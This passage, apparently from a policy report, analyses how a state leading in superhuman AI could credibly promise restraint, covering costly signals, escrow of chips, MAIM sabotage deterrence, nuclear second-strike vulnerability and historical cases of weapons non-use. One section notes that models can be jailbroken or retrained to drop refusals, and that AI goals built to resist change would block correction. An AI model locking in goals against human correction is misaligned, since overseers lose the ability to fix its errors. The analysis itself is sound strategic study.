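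The bargain makes sense for a winner that expects its lead to fade and needs other states' help in the meantime. A decisive strategic advantage would remove both reasons, because its holder could keep its lead and get its way without anyone's consent. Ikenberry's argument therefore fits a large but temporary lead much better than a permanent one. It also depends on whether the institutions create commitments or serve as costly signals, a distinction Martin (2010) draws in *International Institutions*. A government that joins an alliance to signal goodwill may still be free to leave when its aims change.

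Fearon describes a more direct method, in which a rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals take territory to compensate for their own gains. Sharing advanced chips or AI models might be a modern equivalent. The leader would then give up part of its advantage, which is more credible than promising not to use it.

### What overwhelming power does to a promise

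Patell and Guest apply this theory to a United States that acquires superhuman AI well before anyone else. They use "trampling" for the worst use of such a lead, an attack on another country's survival. The promise they consider rules out only trampling, so the United States could still compete, grow rich and defend itself. They present this promise as self-interest, because a preventive war against a major power would probably do the United States severe harm even if it won.

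The power shift problem is that AI could make today's penalties trivial. Suppose the United States handed over a deposit worth a tenth of its national income, which it would lose if it used its advantage against anyone. Losing it would hurt badly today. If AI then made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be worth a hundredth of national income, and a government might forfeit it without much regret. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by treating the offender worse in later dealings, which matters little to a state that no longer needs them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary either, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

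Leaders and their aims change, but most models of promises of restraint treat a state's "type," here its appetite for using its power against others, as fixed. This type shift problem undermines those models. No official has ever held this much power, so rivals have no record to judge by and may assume the worst. The penalty for breaking a promise therefore has to be large enough to restrain a government that may not exist yet, in circumstances that no government has faced.

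### Four ways to pay for a promise

People find a state's promise easier to believe if the state loses something by making or breaking it. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished tying hands, where a state arranges to be penalized if it later breaks a commitment, from sinking costs, where it spends money at once. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more mechanisms, based on when the state pays and whether its later conduct changes how much it pays.

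| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the cost? | How a state might use it to show restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | A public pledge that it would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Money spent on making AI models respect other states' sovereignty |
| Installment costs | Later | No | A fixed budget for that work over many years |
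| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, through a refund | Assets left with a third party |

Real signals often both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizing troops does both, because a state must pay for it whatever happens and it improves the state's odds in a war. In his model, unlike Fearon's, leaders sometimes bluff.

In their appendix, Patell and Guest test each signal in a small game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and its rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that each side loses 30 in a preventive war and that the rival loses 100 if the leader dominates it. An aggressive leader gains 100 from dominating its rival, while a restrained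 one gains nothing. If the leader leaves its advantage unused, both sides score zero.

Sunk costs cannot prove restraint in this game. A restrained leader would pay up to 30 to avoid a war that costs 30. An aggressive leader would pay up to 130, to avoid the war and also collect the 100, and so would match any sum the restrained leader was willing to pay. In an ordinary crisis, a costly gesture can expose a bluffer because the bluffer has less to gain by paying for it, but here the aggressive leader has more to gain from looking harmless.

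Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader incurs them whether or not it keeps its word. Quek also notes that the sender of some signals of this kind may be able to stop incurring the costs. The promise to continue would then need its own guarantee.

Tying hands can work if the penalty for trampling is at least 100, because even an aggressive leader then does better by leaving its advantage unused. The rival still doesn't learn which type of leader it faces, since both types make the same promise. An aggressive leader would reveal itself, by refusing to promise and accepting war, only in the unusual case where the penalty was at least 130 and the leader feared leaving its advantage unused at least as much as it feared war.

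Reducible costs also work at 100 or more, since a leader that keeps its promise gets its deposit back. Patell and Guest consider them among the more promising signals because the loss is material, so it does not depend on whether voters object to a broken promise or whether foreign governments still have any influence. However, it is difficult to make the deposit large enough.

Quek tested all four signals on 1,707 American adults in 2017. They read about a country that threatened war over territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. A high cost made the threat more believable whichever signal the country used. A low cost helped only if the country could recover it by carrying out the threat. These were threats by imaginary countries, so the experiment offers only indirect support for deposits as a sign of restraint.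 It also suggests a risk that people will find a large sunk cost convincing even when an aggressor would willingly bear it.

The signals that change an aggressive leader's behavior work through a penalty, which someone else usually has to impose. If a third party can keep the leader's deposit, the leader can no longer break its promise without penalty, so the self-imposed limit becomes a binding one under the definitions used here.

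### Taking the option away

A state could also try to make trampling impossible, or at least very difficult, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. One version would limit what AI systems can do, for example by removing any ability to design disarming weapons or mount devastating cyberattacks. Another would leave those abilities in place but make the systems refuse to use them for trampling, whoever gave the order.

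Developers cannot yet build the second kind reliably, because users keep finding ways to get models to do things they should refuse. Verification would be harder still. Rivals would have to confirm that every AI system they knew about either could not or would not help with trampling. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, so the United States would also have to show that nobody had altered a system since its inspection. Rivals would also have to rule out systems they did not know about. That could mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country while American developers tried to keep how their models work secret.

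Even if an AI system refused to design weapons, people could turn its scientific discoveries into weapons without its help. A guarantee that also covered those discoveries might block much of the research that makes AI worth having.

AI systems also help build their successors, so one that would never assist with trampling could still help create one that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each generation could refuse to work on a successor unless it carried the same guarantee. This would be extremely hard to engineer, and it conflicts with a basic safety precaution, which is that people should be able to change an AI system's goals if they discover a mistake. A guarantee that nobody can remove would preserve any error in it. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in malicious goals. A guarantee strong enough to reassure a rival might therefore make loss of control more likely.

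### When would a rival attack?

Few governments would start a war over a small risk. In Patell and Guest's model of the type shift problem, the rival waits only while

p ≤ c / V_B,

where p is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive, c is the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and V_B is the rival's loss if the leader tramples it. With the numbers used above, the threshold is 30/100, or 30%. This calculation assumes that the penalty is too small to hold an aggressive government. A penalty of 100 or more would hold the new government as well, unless it valued domination even more highly than 100.

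The formula also assumes that the leader is certain to get a decisive strategic advantage. A real rival would have to estimate the probabilities that such an advantage is possible, that the leader will get it, and that the leader will use it to destroy other states. Multiplying the three gives the overall risk. The percentages below are illustrative.

| The rival's view | Advantage is possible | Leader gets it | Leader uses it | Overall risk | Rival's choice | Highest chance of use at which it waits |
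|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 60% | 70% | 50% | 21% | Waits | 71% |
| Fairly confident | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% | Attacks | 42% |
| Certain | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | Attacks | 30% |

A rival that is unsure about the first two questions waits even if it sees a 50% chance that the leader will use the advantage, so restraint measures only have to keep that estimate from rising above 71%. If the rival is certain about the first two questions, the measures must lower the estimate from 50% to 30%. Lowering it to 30% early gives the leader some protection, because the rival would then wait no matter how confident it later became about the technology.

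The threshold depends on how much the rival would lose by acting and how likely the action is to work. If the rival could stop the project by sabotage at a loss of only 10, it would act at any risk above 10%, so the doubtful rival would no longer wait. If a full attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the project and left the danger unchanged when it failed, the threshold would double to 60%, and even the certain rival would hold back.

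The risk that a promise of restraint will be broken also grows the longer the advantage lasts. If a state with the advantage has a 5% chance each year of its government turning aggressive, the cumulative risk is 23% after five years, 30% after seven and 40% after ten. The same promise might therefore be good enough for a rival that expects to catch up in five years but useless to one that expects never to catch up.

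Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult if rivals are sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage and will want to trample them, though it might still be feasible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They find it more feasible if rivals are unsure, which they consider the more realistic assumption. That was fair in early 2026, when they were writing, but the doubts that make reassurance easier are about the technology, and they are likely to shrink as superhuman AI gets closer. A promise that reassured a rival this year could fail to do so later, even if American intentions stayed the same.

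### What Washington could do

Patell and Guest propose combining several practical measures because no single one would be enough. The easiest is diplomacy. Private assurances are "cheap talk," meaning that they require no sacrifice and prove little. Regular contact is still useful because it lets the United States renew its assurances as governments change and find out whether anyone believes them.

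Patell and Guest also propose that developers write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Officials could probably get around such provisions, but they would signal the government's intentions. Locks built into AI chips might eventually prevent some dangerous capabilities, though they could take several years to develop.

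The rest of the package concerns American institutions. A president could appoint people with a record of restraint to the posts that control the most secret weapons. Agencies could audit any removal of a model's built-in limits and let very few people use the unrestricted version. The Pentagon could stop hiding AI-derived weapons in "waived" programs, whose details it shares with only a handful of members of Congress.

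Congress could also demand a greater say before a first strike, but older definitions of combat might not cover AI-enabled strikes. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The rules on covert action leave another gap. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees beforehand, but in some circumstances can tell only eight congressional leaders, or delay the notice and report "in a timely fashion." Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline.

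These measures would mostly delay a state that decided to break its promise, add witnesses, and make the breach more embarrassing. They could also backfire, since new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

For a more dangerous situation, Patell and Guest describe three speculative mechanisms. One is escrow, in which a state would place valuable assets with a third party. Their best candidate is AI chips, which the United States could house in another country and use remotely. If the United States attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This solves the problem of when to return the deposit, because the chips could stay abroad indefinitely and still be useful. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its main target at the same time.

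Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would work only if they made up most of the arsenal and neither side could fool their sensors. Automatic degradation would switch off or destroy key American assets after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar "snapback" feature, which restored UN sanctions after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to continue sanctions relief. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept mechanisms like these today, and doubt that it obviously should.

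### A reassured rival and a restrained leader

A leader can reassure a rival without restraining itself. In the doubtful case above, the rival waits and there is no preventive war. But if the advantage turns out to be possible and the leader gets it, there is still a 50% chance that the leader will use it. The rival's doubts about the technology prevented a war, but they would not restrain the leader afterward. An aggressor could get through the dangerous period by making sacrifices that impress its rival, while a sincere leader might fail to convince anyone and be attacked.

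The measures in the package also differ in whether they reassure other states or restrain the government that adopts them. Diplomacy mainly reassures. Strict limits on who can use an unrestricted model may restrain a government even if no foreigner hears of them. Escrow could do both, if the deposit were large enough and the host could hold on to it. Patell and Guest's more hopeful conclusion is about preventing a war before a government gains the advantage, and it gives much less reason to expect self-restraint afterward.

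Their promise is also narrower than a frightened rival would want. It rules out attacks on a country's survival, but leaves the leading state free to use its strength in every later dispute over trade, territory or alliances. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks to avoid such a peace. In the example based on Powell's condition, the weaker state attacks because its share would fall from 0.48 to 0.28, even though nobody has threatened to destroy it. Even a fully credible promise of this kind might therefore leave a strong motive for preventive war.

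### Relying less on promises

Patell and Guest cite three shorter publications from early 2026 that discuss restraint or related ideas. One is *AI and Grand Strategy: The Case for Restraint*, an essay by Lonergan and Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The other two come from the research organization RAND, and their proposals depend less on the leader's word.

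The central promise in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is a commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. Mazarr adds that Washington could use its new capabilities with restraint, to avoid seeming intent on subjugating anyone. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so his strategy also relies on good intelligence, continued investment in AI, and above all resilience, which includes dispersing and protecting AI facilities and preparing society to withstand attacks.

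Mazarr is less worried than Patell and Guest about a sudden loss of power. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when a state could gain complete dominance. If he is right, Powell's condition for preventive war, a large and rapid shift in power, may never be met. The forecasts of autumn 2026 make gradual progress a less safe assumption than it was in February. Still, faster AI research at one company would not suddenly give one state a military lead, since governments would need time to turn discoveries into working weapons.

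In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the approach of their earlier RAND essay. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled forces. They do not propose winning the AI race or slowing it. A country that could ride out an attack would have less need to trust other countries' promises.

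Mazarr compares this to the Cold War, when each superpower knew that the other could still retaliate after a first strike. That protection would last only while the leader's AI could not find and disarm the retaliatory forces.

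## Could rival states restrain one that no law restrains?

Fear of its rivals might restrain a powerful state even if it will not restrain itself and no law can make it. Nuclear deterrence already works this way. A state that can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities is very dangerous to invade, whatever the law allows. This ability to retaliate is called a second-strike capability, and superhuman AI might take it away.

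The dispute over decisive strategic advantage is therefore largely about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. If it could, rivals would have to stop the leading state before it built such an AI, which is the idea behind the 2025 proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed this question in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. Lalwani described three ways to defeat a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build missile defenses that could stop any surviving missiles.

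AI could help with each of these. Submarines are the hardest targets, because seawater blocks radar and modern submarines make very little noise. Software that combined sonar, magnetic readings and satellite radar might pick out signs that human analysts miss, such as the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Russia and China keep missiles on trucks that move between hiding places, and AI could search satellite images for the trucks much faster than people can. AI-assisted hackers might delay an order to retaliate.

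In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has been too expensive. It would require dense networks of radar and laser satellites, fleets of underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by automating most of the design work, testing and paperwork. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the state with the AI lead can afford to build more interceptors than its rival can build missiles.

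But that illustration requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. The tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts would only bring an interceptor down to the price of a missile, and the missile's owner could still add decoys, which Winter-Levy says are often much cheaper than interceptors. Even a tenfold saving is a lot to expect, because research and overheads make up only roughly 50–70% of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines. If AI eliminated those costs, rockets would still cost roughly 30–50% of what they do now, and the rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components.

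James Fearon, whose work on the causes of war came up earlier, doubts that any AI lead would be enough. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, he points out that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously, in an operation nobody can test beforehand. To see how demanding this is, suppose a rival has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others.

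| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 110 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4% | 5.5 |
| 99% | 33% | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.11 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

Even if the attack has a 99% chance of destroying each target, it will leave at least one intact two times out of three, and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. To be 99% confident of destroying every target, a leader would need a 99.99% chance against each one, and would have to trust that this figure was right.

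The last column shows why this does not settle the question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a first strike is pointless unless it is almost certain to destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. Another school, which has long influenced American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. For a leader who agrees, AI that cut the number of surviving enemy weapons from five to one could make an attack much more tempting. Deterrence could therefore weaken well before a perfect strike became possible.

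Rivals would also respond, often cheaply. They could hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or play recordings of submarine noise underwater. Fearon passes on a suggestion that Russia could move missile submarines into Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy navies. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a response if the country is destroyed. Fearon's main exception is AI that could control people's minds on a large scale, which he considers fanciful.

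These countermeasures are also dangerous. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears its communications will fail may give junior officers the authority to fire.

### Would rivals have time to adapt?

Countermeasures work only if rivals adopt them in time. The most serious challenge to Fearon's view is that AI might begin to do AI research without human help, so that each generation of systems builds a better one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this an "intelligence recursion" and argues that it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could change their conclusion. If the leader gained military power faster than others could adapt, its rivals would be vulnerable for a time. They might not even notice, because better software for analyzing images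 that a state already collects is nearly invisible, unlike thousands of new satellites.

Espionage could keep the leader's advantage over its rivals small. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a lagging state might keep stealing the leader's models well into the period of rapid progress, though it might have too few chips to make full use of them. The leader would also need time to turn its discoveries into military power. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions. Armed forces rarely adopt a technology as quickly as researchers develop it, and they would test it especially carefully given the stakes of a nuclear attack. These delays are longest for new weapons and shortest for software, so better intelligence analysis is the most likely source of a sudden advantage.

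Superhuman AI seems unlikely to let one state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, unless that state's lead grows faster than the rival can adapt. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, warns that the fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first even if such a strike were impossible.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. The paper argued that if a rival came close to superintelligence, great powers would sabotage its project rather than wait to find out whether their nuclear forces could still protect them. It called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

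Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each major power watches the others' AI projects and threatens to disable any that could give its owner dominance. The mildest attacks would be covert, such as hacking a data center to ruin a training run. If those failed, a state could damage power supplies or chip factories, and as a last resort fire missiles at data centers. The clearest trigger for an attack is the start of an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without humans.

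Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival has anything to attack with, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this strategy to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They say the threat can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project.

The arrangement could be stable because a bid for dominance would fail before it brought any advantage. A state that could see and disable its rival's project would have less reason to race and would not need to trust the rival's promises about how it would use superintelligence. Even the leading state's allies have a reason to want its project stopped, because it could lose control of the AI. To keep the arrangement stable, supporters want states to build data centers far from cities, agree on how sabotage would escalate, allow inspections,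 and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that only a major attack could stop them.

Delaney separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that states should encourage it. The prediction rests on three premises. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it will then respond with attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development.

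### When would a rival strike?

AI research becomes autonomous gradually, whereas everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has exploded. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique written with Delaney, Wildeford says nuclear deterrence works partly because it has a clear red line. Delaney adds that the United States could enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

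METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. A foreign government could read that finding as a warning or as ordinary progress, and would have to spy to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to find out how destructive it would have to be. Small acts of sabotage could also show a rival where the line is. But a laboratory could cross the line into autonomous research without any outward sign, whereas an attack that shuts down a power grid is obvious.

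Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side searching the other's research for signs of danger. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That may be true, but it does not show that a state would obey a threat based on poor information. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the worry that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, saying that most projections are for months or years.

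*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more optimistic because states can get better at monitoring and sabotaging rival projects. One way to do this, which Delaney lists for people who favor MAIM, is for American developers to forgo the strictest cybersecurity so that foreign governments can watch and disrupt their work. Weaker security would also make their models easier to steal.

### What would the threat cost each side?

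Deterrence works only if trying and failing is worse than not trying. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop.

Suppose a state values dominance at 100, loses 10 on any attempt to gain it, and gets zero if it doesn't try. If sabotage would destroy the project but do no other harm, the state gains on average by trying whenever its chance of escaping sabotage is above 10%. If sabotage would also lead to a conflict in which the state loses another 50, that chance must be above 40%. The threat of sabotage therefore deters better when sabotage could lead to war, but the risk of war also makes the rival more reluctant to carry out the threat.

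History gives leaders some reason to defy a rival's threats. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* notes that states including North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly judging that nobody would do enough to stop them. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. A threat against AI projects also works only if each side believes that the other takes superintelligence seriously and would really risk a war over it.

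Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would leave less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This would slow the leading state but not necessarily stop it.

### Targets that are hard to hit

For now, AI projects are easy targets. Frontier data centers contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. The supply chain for advanced chips is fragile, and security at most laboratories is lax. A determined government could reduce some of these weaknesses by burying data centers despite the expense or training a model across many smaller sites.

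Mazarr thinks it is already too late for the most forceful version of the threat, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz doubts that milder sabotage would achieve much if it delayed progress by only a few months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to both hacking and covert sabotage, only ballistic attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival would then have to choose between accepting the leader's progress and starting a major war.

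The threat also works only for a limited time. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could use it to prevent the attack. Pimpale likewise expects sabotage to work only if it comes early, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained the systems it needs.

Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a temporary arrangement that should hold for some years while states work out a more verifiable one. They see the ability to disable a rival's project as a way to enforce an agreement that neither side would otherwise trust. MAIM could therefore help states reach a binding limit on building superhuman AI, but it could do very little about how a government used the technology after acquiring it.

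### Protection instead of threats

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It includes the mutual promises of restraint and the protective measures described earlier, as well as closer monitoring of AI accidents and misuse. In his view, MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making the threat of a first strike permanent.

MAIM works only if rivals can see and damage each other's AI projects, whereas Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its own. His approach makes a surprise attack less attractive but also makes a dangerous project harder for anyone outside the country to stop. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy has the same drawback.

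Mazarr can accept this because he expects gradual progress, and he reports that most Chinese experts seem to see the competition the same way. If he is wrong, a lagging state would have given up its best chance to intervene and have to rely on its nuclear forces.

### Who is left unprotected?

Even if nuclear deterrence survives, it would deter only some of what a government with superhuman AI could do. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker. Deterrence therefore protects a nuclear state's survival and its most important territory, because nobody doubts that the state would run great risks for them, but it gives much less protection to a remote island or a trading privilege. A state with a large AI lead might still win such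 disputes one after another.

States without nuclear weapons are far more exposed. Only nine countries have them, and Fearon expects AI to make conventional forces more effective against the rest, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Some of those countries rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, which is useless if the ally is the state that needs restraining. Japan and Germany would be in that position if the United States misused its lead in AI.

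Fear of retaliation may discourage governments from using chemical or biological weapons on each other, as it may have done with gas in the Second World War, but it does not protect people who cannot retaliate. An insurgent group or an exiled opposition movement, for example, usually cannot threaten a major power with unacceptable damage.

A government's own citizens are in the same position. Foreign sabotage might protect them by accident if it prevented the AI from being built. But rivals would act to secure their own survival and would have little reason to attack a system used only to watch or control that government's own people. If the United States and China advanced at the same pace, as supporters of MAIM hope, each could use its AI on its own population without threatening the other.

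Nuclear weapons can protect a government from outsiders who want to restrain it. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times larger than North Korea's but little power to coerce it. Fearon observes that North Korea's nuclear forces make its ruling family quite secure against invasion. A government with superhuman AI and a secure nuclear arsenal would have the same protection, however it treated its own people.

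## When have states held back from a weapon without being forced to?

Governments have left powerful weapons unused, sometimes against enemies that could not retaliate with the same kind of weapon. Their reasons matter because a government with superhuman AI and a secure nuclear arsenal would have little to fear from outsiders. If past leaders held back mainly out of conscience or habit, a future leader might do the same, but their example is much less reassuring if they held back because the weapon was of little use or the enemy could retaliate.

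Six cases help to separate these reasons. The same questions apply to each: how useful the weapon was, whether the target could retaliate, whether outsiders could see a breach, who made the decision, how long the restraint lasted, and what sustained or ended it. Two of the cases involve treaties, but neither treaty had inspectors or a reliable penalty, so each government largely decided for itself whether to comply.

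### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, which makes it the closest precedent for a state that acquires superhuman AI first. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that American leaders saw the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a continuation of the firebombing that had already burned most of Japan's large cities. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted to drop as many more bombs as were ready. President Truman grew reluctant to use more after learning how much the first two had destroyed, though he began to think he might have to use a third.

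After Japan surrendered, Truman did not use the atomic bomb again, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. He sent B-29 bombers to Britain during that crisis, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

The atomic monopoly gave him a large advantage, but it fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could also have responded by overrunning Western Europe.

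Truman also offered to give up the atomic bomb, on conditions. In June 1946 his delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mines onward, and inspect the rest. No state could veto punishing a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the authority was working.

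The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before setting up controls, and it refused to give up its veto. The American plan required Soviet leaders to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. Stalin was already trying to build a bomb, and under the Soviet plan the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check. This was a pure case of the commitment problem, and the talks were deadlocked by the end of 1946.

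American self-restraint in these years therefore applied only to using the bomb. Truman would not give it up in return for a promise, and he kept building more. He also knew that the monopoly would end, which it did sooner than most of his advisers expected, so the Soviet Union might one day do in return whatever the United States did with the bomb.

### Why has nobody used a nuclear weapon since 1945?

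The United States has held back from using nuclear weapons even when it had little or no nuclear retaliation to fear. Deterrence, the usual explanation for such restraint, fits most of the Cold War, but Price and Tannenwald point out that it explains little about the first ten years, when the United States had a virtual monopoly and faced crises in Berlin, Korea, the Taiwan Strait and Indochina. It also cannot explain why American officials effectively ruled out nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1991, since Iraq had none.

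Another explanation is that nuclear weapons were seldom the best tool available. In the early years the United States had few bombs to spare, and commanders doubted they would achieve much on some battlefields. Allies also objected. Price and Tannenwald accept that these concerns affected particular decisions, but they think moral judgment influenced even how militarily useful the bomb seemed. American leaders came to see it as "disproportionate" and its use as at odds with their idea of their country, which made it look less useful.

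Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, calls this judgment a taboo, meaning the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, not the record of non-use. The taboo works as a "bright line" because anyone who crosses it, even with a small bomb, enters a new world with unpredictable consequences.

Tannenwald quotes a 1956 prediction by Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that countries everywhere would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as they could get them. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had agreed that the taboo on the bomb would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was affecting them.

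In Tannenwald's account, the American government resisted the taboo against using nuclear weapons for years because it wanted to keep the right to rely on them. A worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons pressed for the taboo anyway. The nuclear stalemate between the superpowers helped only from the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had already appeared. If this is right, people with no power to punish the United States still changed what its leaders were willing to do. It also means that the taboo was never purely self-imposed, since a president who broke it would have faced outrage from voters and allies.

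The law followed slowly. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held in extreme cases of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. The treaty banning nuclear weapons came later and binds none of the states that have them.

Showing that the nuclear taboo works by itself would require a case in which leaders refused to use a nuclear weapon even though it offered a large gain and the enemy could not retaliate. Such cases are hard to find. Skeptics observe that the United States never faced a non-nuclear war in which its vital interests were at stake. Price and Tannenwald reply that American leaders considered using the bomb over much smaller interests, so they did not always regard it as a last resort. This shows that early leaders felt less inhibited, but not that later ones would resist a strong temptation.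 In the 1991 war with Iraq, a small nuclear weapon might have been effective in the desert, but the United States and its allies won in six weeks without one. The taboo probably made nuclear use politically damaging enough to rule it out when the military gain was small, but nobody knows whether it would prevent use if the gain were large.

### Would the public object?

Survey experiments can test restraint under temptations that states have not actually faced. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave Americans a news story about a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb, and asked them to choose between a conventional strike and a nuclear one. About one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

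Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them largely by military usefulness. Those who opposed using them seemed to fear mainly that other states would follow the precedent and attack the United States or its allies. A state with a lasting lead in superhuman AI would have much less reason for that fear, because no other state could do the same to it.

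*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a higher-stakes scenario that recreated Truman's choice in a modern setting. In the scenario, as War on the Rocks summarizes it, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can order a ground invasion likely to kill another 20,000, or end the war with an air strike on Iranian civilians. Different groups of participants read about different strikes.

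| Air strike | Iranian civilians killed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% preferred it to the invasion |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% preferred it to the invasion |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 60% would approve of it |

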